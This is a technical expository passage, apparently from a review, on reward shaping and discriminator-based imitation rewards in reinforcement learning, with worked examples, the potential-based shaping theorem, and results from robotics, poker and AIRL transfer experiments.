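The cloning weight α showed a similar pattern, and a value of about 0.1 was enough for most of the gain. AIRL's learned reward favoured pushing right almost everywhere, so agents trained on it never learned to rock back and forth to build up speed. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured different actions at different positions and speeds, and agents trained on it reached the goal.

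The researchers also tried two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, where the payoff comes only at the end of each hand. They learned reward functions from records of strong human players and trained agents on them with a standard value-learning algorithm. In a million tournaments against an agent trained on the payoff alone, the Hybrid-AIRL agent won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, while the AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizable.

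But β was 0 in poker, so these results come from the cloning term and the noise, and don't measure the effect of tying f to known rewards. The records also omit hands that players folded, so the agents had to learn from the other actions.

### Motion style in robots

Roboticists now commonly add a discriminator's reward to the task reward, mostly to make movement look natural rather than to deal with sparse rewards. In *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced for animated characters, the reference is a set of motion clips from people or animals. The discriminator receives pairs of successive states and scores how natural the movement looks. A separate task reward specifies what the robot should do, such as walk at a commanded speed. According to *ADP* (2026), a short account of this work, Escontrela and colleagues used AMP on a four-legged robot in place of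 a complicated hand-designed reward, and the robot moved naturally and used energy efficiently.

*Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner, 2025) gives a typical version. The discriminator outputs an unrestricted score d instead of a probability, and training pushes d towards 1 for the reference and −1 for the agent. The reward is 1 − 0.25(d − 1)², or 0 if that is negative. The optimal d is 2D* − 1, so the reward equals 1 − (1 − D*)², which is 0.94, 0.75 and 0.56 for D* = 0.75, 0.50 and 0.33. Like GAIL's reward, it is never negative and so has a survival bias.

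The reference motion was less than two seconds of a German shepherd walking and trotting. The total reward weighted imitation at 0.6 and the task reward at 0.4. The task reward combined forward speed with penalties for drifting sideways and other unwanted motion. In simulation, the robot followed the dog's gait closely on flat ground and also learned to cross ground with waves up to 3 centimetres high.

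The task rewards in this line of work are usually dense, since the robot gets feedback on its speed at every step. The results therefore show that the two rewards can work together, but they are weak evidence about tasks with sparse rewards.

The reference motions may not cover the whole task. Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Learning to Walk in Costume*, where they trained Cosmo, a 25-kilogram entertainment robot with a 4-kilogram head. Their human motion recordings contained only fixed walking speeds and no information about the robot's unusual balance, so they added recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional controller at the full range of commanded speeds.

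*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses two discriminators, one trained on getting up after a fall and the other on walking and running. The robot's current state determines which one supplies the reward, so a fallen robot gets no reward for motion that resembles walking.

*Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports poor results from adding an AMP reward to a full set of task rewards and hand-written style rewards for a four-legged robot. The resulting policies followed speed commands poorly, stayed too close to the reference motions or lost a coherent gait. The reference motions came from flat ground, but crossing obstacles required different movements. The reward weights were the same as in the other baseline experiments, so some of the trouble may come from the balance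 between the reward terms rather than from the discriminator.

### Choosing the weight

Engineers mostly choose the weights by trial and error. *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives style a weight of 0.8 and the speed-tracking task 0.2, while Lessa and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.4. DIRECT used a different weight for rewards that arrive late than for rewards given at every step. In their version of POfD, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 0.1 and left the discriminator's reward unscaled.

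These numbers can't be compared directly, because their effect depends on the size and timing of both rewards. Suppose an attempt lasts 1,000 steps and earns a task return of 3,000, all given at the end. With a weight of 0.1, the final reward is 300. Discounted to the first step at γ = 0.99, it is only 0.013. If D is 0.5 throughout, GAIL's formula gives 0.69 per step, for a discounted total of 69. The task reward therefore has almost no influence on the early steps, even though 300 is much larger than 0.69. This may be part of the reason POfD did poorly with delayed rewards in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

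The balance between the two rewards also shifts during training. As the agent comes to resemble the reference, the discriminator's rewards become nearly constant, so differences in the task reward have more influence on learning. If the agent then departs from the reference to earn more task reward, the discriminator detects the difference and gives it lower rewards, which start to push it back toward the reference.

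Reports differ on how sensitive training is to the reward weights. *T-GMP* (2026), which sums task, smoothness, style and foot-placement rewards for a humanoid, found that the style reward made training much less sensitive to the other weights. Its motion prior accounts for the terrain, so the reference probably conflicts with the task less often than flat-ground recordings do. Flores Alvarez and colleagues found that a higher style weight made Cosmo's walk more human-like but somewhat less robust.

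*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) introduces ConsMimic, which adjusts the weight automatically. It maximises the style reward on the condition that the task return stays above a chosen fraction of the best achievable return. If the return falls below that level, the weight on the task rises, and if it is above, the weight falls and the style reward has more influence. The engineer still has to choose the fraction, but "at least 90% of the best task return" is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.4. The method also needs an estimate of the best return, which is hard to get in a sparse-reward task that no agent has yet solved.

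Some methods for training language models multiply the discriminator's score by a verifier's correctness score instead of adding the two, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however closely it resembles the reference.

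## Hand-designed reward shaping

A discriminator needs examples to compare the agent with. Reward shaping needs only an engineer who understands the task and can write the extra feedback as a function F(s, a, s′), which gives a bonus or penalty for moving from state s to state s′ with action a. The agent then trains on

r(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

where r is the task reward. The sum serves only for training. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out, success still means a high return on r alone.

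Reward shaping comes from animal training. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Engineers can similarly reward an artificial agent for reaching subgoals, such as picking up a key, and for each step closer to its goal.

### Riding in circles

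These bonuses can easily go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so each lap earned another bonus.

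In a talk on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the engineer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. An agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

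Parr describes a soccer robot with a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates beside the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. A smaller bonus might fix this, but the right size is hard to find. (An agent with an always-positive discriminator reward can loop for much the same reason.)

### The shaping theorem

The paper behind Klassen's talk contains a general solution. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state a score Φ(s), its *potential*, and use the discounted change in potential as the bonus:

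F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give 3 extra points for a step forward, but a step back now takes away 3 extra points. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points overall.

The theorem shows that adding a bonus of this form does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any function Φ of the state, even a badly mistaken one. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

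The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. If an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total of the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens with every state along the way, so only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every route. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way, shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from s₀, so their ranking stays the same.

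The argument also works from any later state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. A nearly optimal policy also stays within the same margin of optimal.

### The corridor with a potential

In the ten-move corridor, a natural potential is Φ = −k, where k is the number of moves left. Without discounting, the agent gets a shaping bonus of 1 for a step forward, −1 for a step back and 0 for walking into a wall. With γ = 0.9, the corresponding bonuses from a state with k moves left are 0.1k + 0.9, 0.1k − 0.9 and 0.1k. The table leaves out the task reward.

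| Moves left (k) | Step forward | Step back | Into a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | not possible | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The bonus for walking into a wall doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that is five moves from the goal and walks into the wall forever gets 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 5. An agent that walks straight to the goal also gets bonuses that total 5 after discounting, plus 0.66 from the task reward, so its advantage is 0.66, the same as without shaping.

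Bahrpeyma points out that, contrary to a common misstatement, a loop can produce positive bonuses under potential-based shaping. The theorem guarantees only that no policy can gain an advantage by looping.

### Why other bonuses are not always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, only potential-based bonuses are certain to preserve the best policy. Multiplying the task reward by a positive constant also preserves it.

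The case without discounting shows why. If the bonuses around a loop add up to 1, an agent that can repeat the loop forever will eventually earn more from it than from any fixed reward for finishing. If they add up to −1, they could stop an agent from repeating a loop that earns 0.5 points of task reward each time. The bonuses around every loop must therefore add up to zero to be safe in every environment. If the agent can always get back to a fixed starting state, the total bonus from there to any state s is then the same by every route. This total is the potential Φ(s), and each bonus is the difference in potential between two states.

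The original proof assumed that almost any transition between states might be possible. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened the result in *Calculus on MDPs*, and according to *Reward Shaping* their version needs weaker assumptions.

Despite the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless. A designer who knows more about the environment, or who corrects the bonuses later, has more freedom in choosing them. Bahrpeyma describes a method for tasks with a definite end that subtracts every bonus before the attempt ends. Another method uses the agent's own value estimates to correct any bonus that would make a worse action look better. On Montezuma's Revenge, the second method kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without shaping.

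### Where an attempt ends

The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) can change which policy is optimal if attempts can end in states with different potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10, even though its task reward is lower.

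Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state an attempt ends, including when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it.

This restores the guarantee but has a price when rewards are sparse. In the ten-move corridor, every failed attempt now has a total of exactly 10, and a success has 10.39. The failures are tied, just as they were without shaping. An agent that never leaves the first cell gets 1.0 for each of its first nine moves and then 10 for the last one, because its potential jumps from −10 to 0. A learning method that only compares the totals of whole attempts therefore gets no new information from the bonuses. The benefit goes to methods that update their estimates step by step, because a correct move has a higher immediate reward than the alternatives. (PPO usually mixes the two approaches.)

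*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) raises the same objection and deliberately leaves the final potentials as they are. In the corridor, a failed attempt that ends four moves from the goal would then total 8.61, and one that ends nine moves away would total 6.86. Giving higher totals to failed attempts that end closer to the goal should speed up learning, but the shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

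### Potentials as starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping rewards with a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as adding that potential to the initial Q-values. Q-learning updates its estimate Q(s, a) of an action's value after every step, using the highest estimate in the next state.

Suppose one agent starts with all estimates at 0 and receives shaping rewards. A second agent receives no shaping, but its estimates start at Φ(s) for every action in state s. Both agents step from five moves away to four. The first agent's error is 1.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.4. The second agent's error is 0 + 0.9 × (−4) − (−5), which is also 1.4. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two agents make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences.

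The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for those actions, so the two agents behave alike. For a small task with a table of estimates, Wiewiora therefore suggests starting the table at Φ instead of using shaping. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

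The result explains why a wrong potential does no permanent harm to this kind of learner: it acts as a set of starting estimates, which experience gradually corrects. A potential can still waste time, because starting estimates strongly affect how an agent explores. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

### Safe shaping can still be slow

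The corridor potential Φ = −k has this problem. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with estimates of 0, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and happens to walk into a wall first. If it is five moves from the goal, it gets a shaping reward of 0.5. Walking into the wall now has a higher estimate than the three untried moves, so the agent keeps doing it, and the estimate climbs towards 5. The agent can discover that going forward is better only by making an occasional random move.

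Changing the potential to Φ = 1 − k/10, with 0 at the goal, fixes this. With five moves left, a step forward now gets 0.04, a move into a wall −0.05 and a step back −0.14. The new potential ranks the cells before the goal in the same order as the old one, and in theory the best policy is the same.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect of shaping depends heavily on the agent's initial value estimates. They first used what should be the best possible potential, the true value of each state under the optimal policy. With this potential, the shaped reward is 0 for every optimal move and negative for all others. In a 25-by-25 gridworld, agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at −1 or 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps.

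Müller and Kudenko then derived a constant to add to the potential to suit the agent's starting estimates and the usual task reward. In a gridworld with a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their starting estimates. The effect also appeared with neural networks. On Mountain Car, which gives a reward of −1 per step, they used the car's speed as the potential. Only two of the constants they tried led to reliable solutions, and the better one cancelled the −1.

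Adding a constant to the potential may create a large reward or penalty for ending an attempt, because the potential of final states must stay at zero. In a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, some agents got stuck moving around the place where an earlier attempt had run out of time.

Discounting can also penalize slow progress. When the potential Φ is positive, a step earns a positive bonus only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.5, this threshold is just over 0.005, so a robot whose potential rises by 0.004 in one step gets a small penalty. Potentials that grow exponentially reduce this problem.

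A potential can also mislead the agent. One based on straight-line distance penalises correct moves when the route leads away from the goal, as it sometimes does in a winding corridor. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) tested this with PPO in a gridworld with lava, where the agent could see only part of the grid. The researchers fixed their experimental conditions and statistical tests in advance and changed only the reward. A potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. However, calculating the shortest-route potential requires a map and a route-finding program, which together nearly solve the task.

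### Potentials that change during training

An engineer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The sum still cancels, because the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. This kind of shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting estimates, because those can't include later changes in the potential.

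Devlin and Kudenko tested the proof with deliberately useless potentials. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher in states further from the goal. Both versions slowed learning, but the agents still found the 41-step route. These experiments used a table of estimates in a small maze, so they provide little evidence of how well a large neural network would perform.

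Bahrpeyma identifies a problem for methods that store and reuse old experience. If the program updates the potential of s′ in a stored step but keeps the old potential of s, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. Updating both potentials avoids this, but the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem each time the potentials change.

### Rewards written by hand in practice

Parr says everybody changed how they did shaping after the 1999 paper, though some leave out the discount. Potentials are common in gridworlds, where distance is easy to calculate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), for example, trains simulated people to walk to a goal using a potential equal to minus the number of rows and columns left.

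*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that rewards for walking humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, covering aspects such as posture, joint positions and foot placement. The reward is a weighted sum of these terms, and engineers have to choose every weight. Three candidate values for each of 20 weights would give about 3.5 billion combinations.

*Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) uses a typical list of weighted reward terms, including 2.5 for turning at the commanded rate, 2.0 for walking at the commanded speed, 1.0 for staying upright and 0.2 for keeping the feet flat. *FORGE* (2026) divides its reward into task, step-timing, gait and regularisation terms. It also rewards arm swings, which have little effect on its simplified model of the robot's motion but help a later stage of training. The code for a standard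 simulated humanoid, which *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints, adds a bonus once an uprightness score passes 0.93 and a penalty once a joint passes 98% of its range.

Most such terms reward the robot for being in a good state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for moving to a better one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two approaches on a humanoid. If a robot holds an uprightness score of 0.9, the direct version gives it 0.9 at every step, which creates a survival bias. At γ = 0.99, the potential-based version gives it −0.009 per step because the score has not improved.

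The theorem doesn't apply to these weighted sums. Often it can't, because it compares a shaped task with an original one, and many walking robots are trained without a separate task reward. For those robots, the weighted sum defines the task, so changing a weight changes what the robot is trained to do.

A shaped reward may not need so many terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* criticises long lists of reward terms for making tuning difficult and training brittle. Its shorter list was enough to train two kinds of humanoid to walk robustly over rough ground, and it worked with three learning algorithms. The main terms rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate, so the reward was still dense.

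Denser rewards also helped in other recent experiments. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the reward gave −1 per step and 100 for success, and the other also rewarded turns according to their direction and size. The denser reward sped up learning, but over five runs both versions led to the same final performance. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained agents on eight robot tasks. They could solve most of the tasks only with a dense reward or with a potential that a neural network had estimated from camera images, and every version failed on one assembly task. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the estimated potential either, because an image shows only part of the state.

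Shaping can also make training worse. *RECREG* (2026) added automatically generated potentials to two algorithms that learn under safety rules. The first became less stable and settled on a worse policy. The second ended up with the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover what an agent will learn in a limited time.

Some researchers now try to automate the design work. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to help build the potential, and keeps improving the potential throughout training. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's proof that changing the potential during training does not alter which policies are optimal.

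## Is a discriminator's reward a form of shaping?

When the agent receives a discriminator's reward on top of the task reward, it counts as shaping in the broad sense, which covers any extra reward added to speed up learning. Guo and colleagues call the discriminator in GASIL a "learned shaped reward function", and Kang and colleagues describe POfD as "dynamic reward reshaping". In the strict sense, shaping means a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves the best policy unchanged. A discriminator's reward generally doesn't have this form, and it doesn't come with this guarantee.

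Guo and colleagues' remark that reward shaping helps learning without changing the optimal policy is true only of shaping in the strict sense, which does not include GASIL's reward. They also connect GASIL to research on *optimal rewards*, which starts from the idea that the reward that defines a task may not be the best one to learn from. On that view, a changed reward is acceptable if the agent ends up doing better, but we have to judge this by experiment rather than by a theorem.

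The argument against the strict sense has four steps:

1. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, only potential-based bonuses are certain to preserve the best policy.
2. The discounted total of a potential-based bonus is the same for every route from a given start, as long as the potential is zero where attempts end.
3. The ideal discriminator's log-odds depend on how often the reference and the agent take each step. Their total is high for the reference's route and low for a route that the reference never takes.
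4. The discriminator's reward is therefore not potential-based in general, and it can change which policy is best.

The first step shows only that other bonuses are not guaranteed to be safe. We need an example to show that a discriminator's reward can do harm.

### A demonstrated detour

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a short route of 2 steps or a detour of 4 steps. The goal pays 1, so at γ = 0.9 the short route has a return of 0.9 and the detour 0.729. The demonstrator always took the detour. To keep the arithmetic simple, we freeze the discriminator at a point where D is 0.9 for every step of the detour and 0.1 for every step of the short route. The log-odds reward is then 2.20 per step on the detour and −2.20 on the short route. If we add it to the task reward with weight w, the returns are

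Short route: 0.9 − 2.20w × (1 + 0.9) = 0.9 − 4.17w

Detour: 0.729 + 2.20w × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.729 + 7.56w

The detour becomes the better route once w exceeds about 0.015. With w = 0.1, the detour earns 1.48 and the short route earns 0.48. The other common reward formulas also reverse the ranking, at weights of about 0.022 for −log(1 − D) and 0.043 for log D.

No choice of the potential Φ can change which route has the higher return. Shaping subtracts Φ(start) from the return of both routes, so the short route stays ahead by 0.171.

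### Retraining doesn't remove the problem

The frozen example holds the discriminator fixed, but in practice it changes as the agent learns. With an ideal discriminator retrained after every update, POfD's objective is the expected return minus λ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. We can also find the best policy for this objective by letting the agent take the detour with some probability and comparing the two occupancy measures as shares of discounted steps.

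With λ = 0.1, the best policy takes the detour about 8% of the time, and its average task return is 0.886 instead of 0.9. The share of detours grows with λ, and when λ is above about 0.9, the best policy always takes the detour. The change is much more gradual than with a frozen discriminator. A small weight lowers the task return only slightly here, but it still changes the optimal policy.

In theory, any positive weight on the discriminator's reward changes the optimal policy if the reference sometimes takes a detour. If the agent never takes the detour, the ideal discriminator outputs 1 for the detour's steps, and their reward, −log(1 − D), is infinite. An occasional detour is then always worth the small loss of task reward. The same reasoning applies to any task in which the reference sometimes takes an action that no policy that is optimal for the task takes. A real discriminator never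 outputs exactly 1, though, so a tiny weight may do no harm.

An optimal reference doesn't cause this conflict, because copying it exactly gives both the highest possible return and zero divergence. If several policies are equally good, the divergence favours the reference. Gradually reducing the weight to zero, as LOGO in effect does, also removes the conflict by the end of training.

### Reward ambiguity

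AIRL, the source of the log-odds reward, is the best case for calling a discriminator's reward shaping in the strict sense. It was designed to address a problem in inverse reinforcement learning that follows from the shaping theorem. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so we can't tell from an expert's behaviour whether the expert's reward included a shaping bonus. An expert who walks straight down the ten-move corridor might be maximising a reward of 1 at the goal, or that reward plus a shaping bonus for every step forward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a version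 of this for agents that also get a bonus for varying their actions, and adds a rule for picking one of the equivalent rewards.

Skalse and colleagues consider this ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This holds when the learned reward is used to train a new agent in the same environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that it may not hold in a different environment.

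Suppose a program has learned a shaped reward for the corridor as a function of the state and action. Five moves from the goal, it gives 1.4 for going east, the correct move, which is the shaping bonus calculated earlier for Φ = −k. Someone then builds a wall to the east of that cell. A true potential-based bonus for going east would fall to 0.5, because it depends on where the agent ends up, but the learned function still gives 1.4. An agent that walks into the wall forever collects a discounted total of 14, compared with 5.7 for walking from that cell to the goal in the original corridor.

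### AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore build a shaping term into f, the learned function in AIRL's discriminator:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are neural networks. The terms with h have exactly the form of potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. h is meant to absorb any shaping and leave g as the expert's true reward.

In the ideal case this is what happens. When the agent matches the expert, the discriminator's log-odds, f − log π(a|s), are 0 everywhere, so f must equal the log of the expert's probability of the action. AIRL assumes that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, and for such an expert this log-probability equals the action's advantage. In an environment without randomness, the advantage is

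r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

where r is the true reward and V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals r and h equals V*, apart from constants. The learned function f is therefore the true reward plus strict potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential.

If the true reward is sparse, such as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, g will be just as sparse. All the step-by-step guidance is in h, which is reliable only in the training environment. Reusing g elsewhere gives a correct reward but may bring back the original exploration problem.

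### What the result assumes

The proof requires the expert to be optimal for the true reward. If the expert takes the detour, AIRL searches for a reward that makes the detour optimal, and adding that reward to the task reward can still favour the wrong route. So AIRL does not restore the guarantee when the demonstrations are imperfect.

The true reward and g must also depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it is to work under all possible dynamics. The environment must be deterministic and *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. The corridor is decomposable because each cell before the goal can lead either to itself, when the agent bumps into a wall, or to the next cell.

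Decomposability isn't enough for AIRL to recover the reward if moves have random outcomes. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three states. The middle state leads to itself or to either of the others with equal probability, and an agent that reaches one of the others stays there. All three states are linked, but AIRL still can't recover the reward. The original proof assumes that all possible next states must have the same potential, but with random outcomes, only the average potential after each action has to be the same.

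Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, on the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They think most real environments meet it, although nobody can check this when the dynamics are unknown. Their condition isn't sufficient either, because if every action had the same effect, one could infer nothing about the reward from the expert's choices, whatever the rank of the matrix.

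Finally, the agent's reward during training is the full log-odds, f − log π(a|s), rather than f alone. The −log π(a|s) term depends on the agent's own policy, which a potential on states does not. Suppose the expert takes an action with a probability of 0.8 and the agent with 0.25. In the ideal case, f is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22, and the reward is log 0.8 − log 0.25 ≈ 1.16. Once the agent also reaches 0.8, the reward falls to 0. Summed over an attempt, the −log π terms act as an entropy bonus, so the agent is also rewarded for varying its actions. The claim that AIRL produces a strictly shaped reward is therefore true of the finished function f, under ideal conditions, but not of the reward that trained the agent.

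### Do the learned rewards transfer?

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where state 0 gave a reward of 1. When g depended only on the state, it matched the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, it matched the advantage instead. After they changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the reward that could depend on the action led to a policy only slightly better than random.

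They then tried two harder changes. In a maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go round the other side. With a four-legged simulated "ant", they shrank and disabled two of the front legs, so it needed a new way of moving. Each test trained a fresh agent on the finished reward, except that GAIL's policy was simply reused. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores over five runs:

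| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on the state | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Older method that classifies whole trajectories, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the maze. The ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On Half Cheetah, where the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored 1,840 without the restriction and 892 with it.

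Zhang and colleagues repeated the two tests and added three more, including an ant with legs twice as long. They compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds its own entropy bonus. SAC was much better at imitating the expert, but the rewards learned with it transferred poorly. The best combination used PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train the new agent. It performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five tests.

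Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has recovered the true reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy. Their proof assumes that the expert maximizes only the return, while the learner also maximizes entropy. Fu and colleagues' derivation gives both the same objective, so the extra term doesn't appear. In these experiments SAC also counted entropy twice, because AIRL's log-odds reward already includes it, which may explain part of the poor transfer.

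*f-IRL* (2020) avoids AIRL's separate shaping network by learning a reward on states directly. Its guarantee relies on a theorem based on Fu and colleagues' result, so it also applies only when the true reward depends on states alone.

### Using the discriminator's score as a potential

A simpler method keeps the guarantee even with a flawed reference. We can use the discriminator's score as the potential Φ and reward the agent with the discounted change in Φ instead of the score itself.

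In the detour example, suppose the discriminator receives only states and outputs 0.9 for each of the three cells on the detour and 0.1 for the cell on the short route. It outputs 0.5 at the start, which both routes share, so the log-odds there are 0. We set the potential to 0 at the goal. The table compares using these scores as a reward with using them as a potential.

| Step | Log-odds as a reward | Log-odds as a potential |
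|---|---|---|
| Short route, step 1 | −2.20 | −1.98 |
| Short route, step 2 | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| **Short route, discounted total** | **−4.17** | **0** |
| Detour, step 1 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Detour, steps 2 and 3 | 2.20 each | −0.22 each |
| Detour, step 4 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| **Detour, discounted total** | **7.56** | **0** |

In the left column, the score belongs to each step, as in the earlier calculation. With the potential, the agent still gets a bonus for starting down the demonstrated route, so it is likely to try that route early. It loses the bonus by the time it reaches the goal, so the short route still has the higher return. If the discriminator continues to train, the guarantee still holds under Devlin and Kudenko's formula for changing potentials.

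Preserving the best policy isn't always desirable. A roboticist who uses motion clips to make a robot walk naturally wants to change the best policy, because the fastest gait may look terrible. Potential-based shaping would help the robot discover a natural gait, but the fastest gait would still be optimal.

### Potentials from demonstrations

The idea is older than GAIL. In 2015, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential from demonstrations without a discriminator. To score a state and action, their program finds the most similar demonstrated state in which the demonstrator took the same action. The potential is

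Φ(s, a) = exp(−d² / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the two states after scaling every measurement to run from 0 to 1, and σ sets how far a demonstration's influence reaches. With σ = 0.2, the potential is 1 at a demonstrated state, 0.90 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.08 at a distance of 1. An action that nobody demonstrated has a potential of 0.

On Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, shaping with a 128-step demonstration greatly sped up learning, even though 5% of the demonstrated moves were random. Shaping also needed far fewer demonstrated steps than pure imitation to reach a nearly optimal policy. With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, methods that fitted a classifier to the demonstrations did better than shaping. The classifier smoothed out the random moves, all of which were included in the shaping potential.

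The researchers also used a version of Super Mario Bros, with four demonstrators whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. A single run from any of them sped up learning, and the agents' final policies were at least as good as those from the other methods. Kang and colleagues later wrote that this approach needs a large amount of perfect demonstration data. These results are hard to reconcile with that claim, although both tasks are much simpler than the robot tasks Kang and colleagues had in mind.

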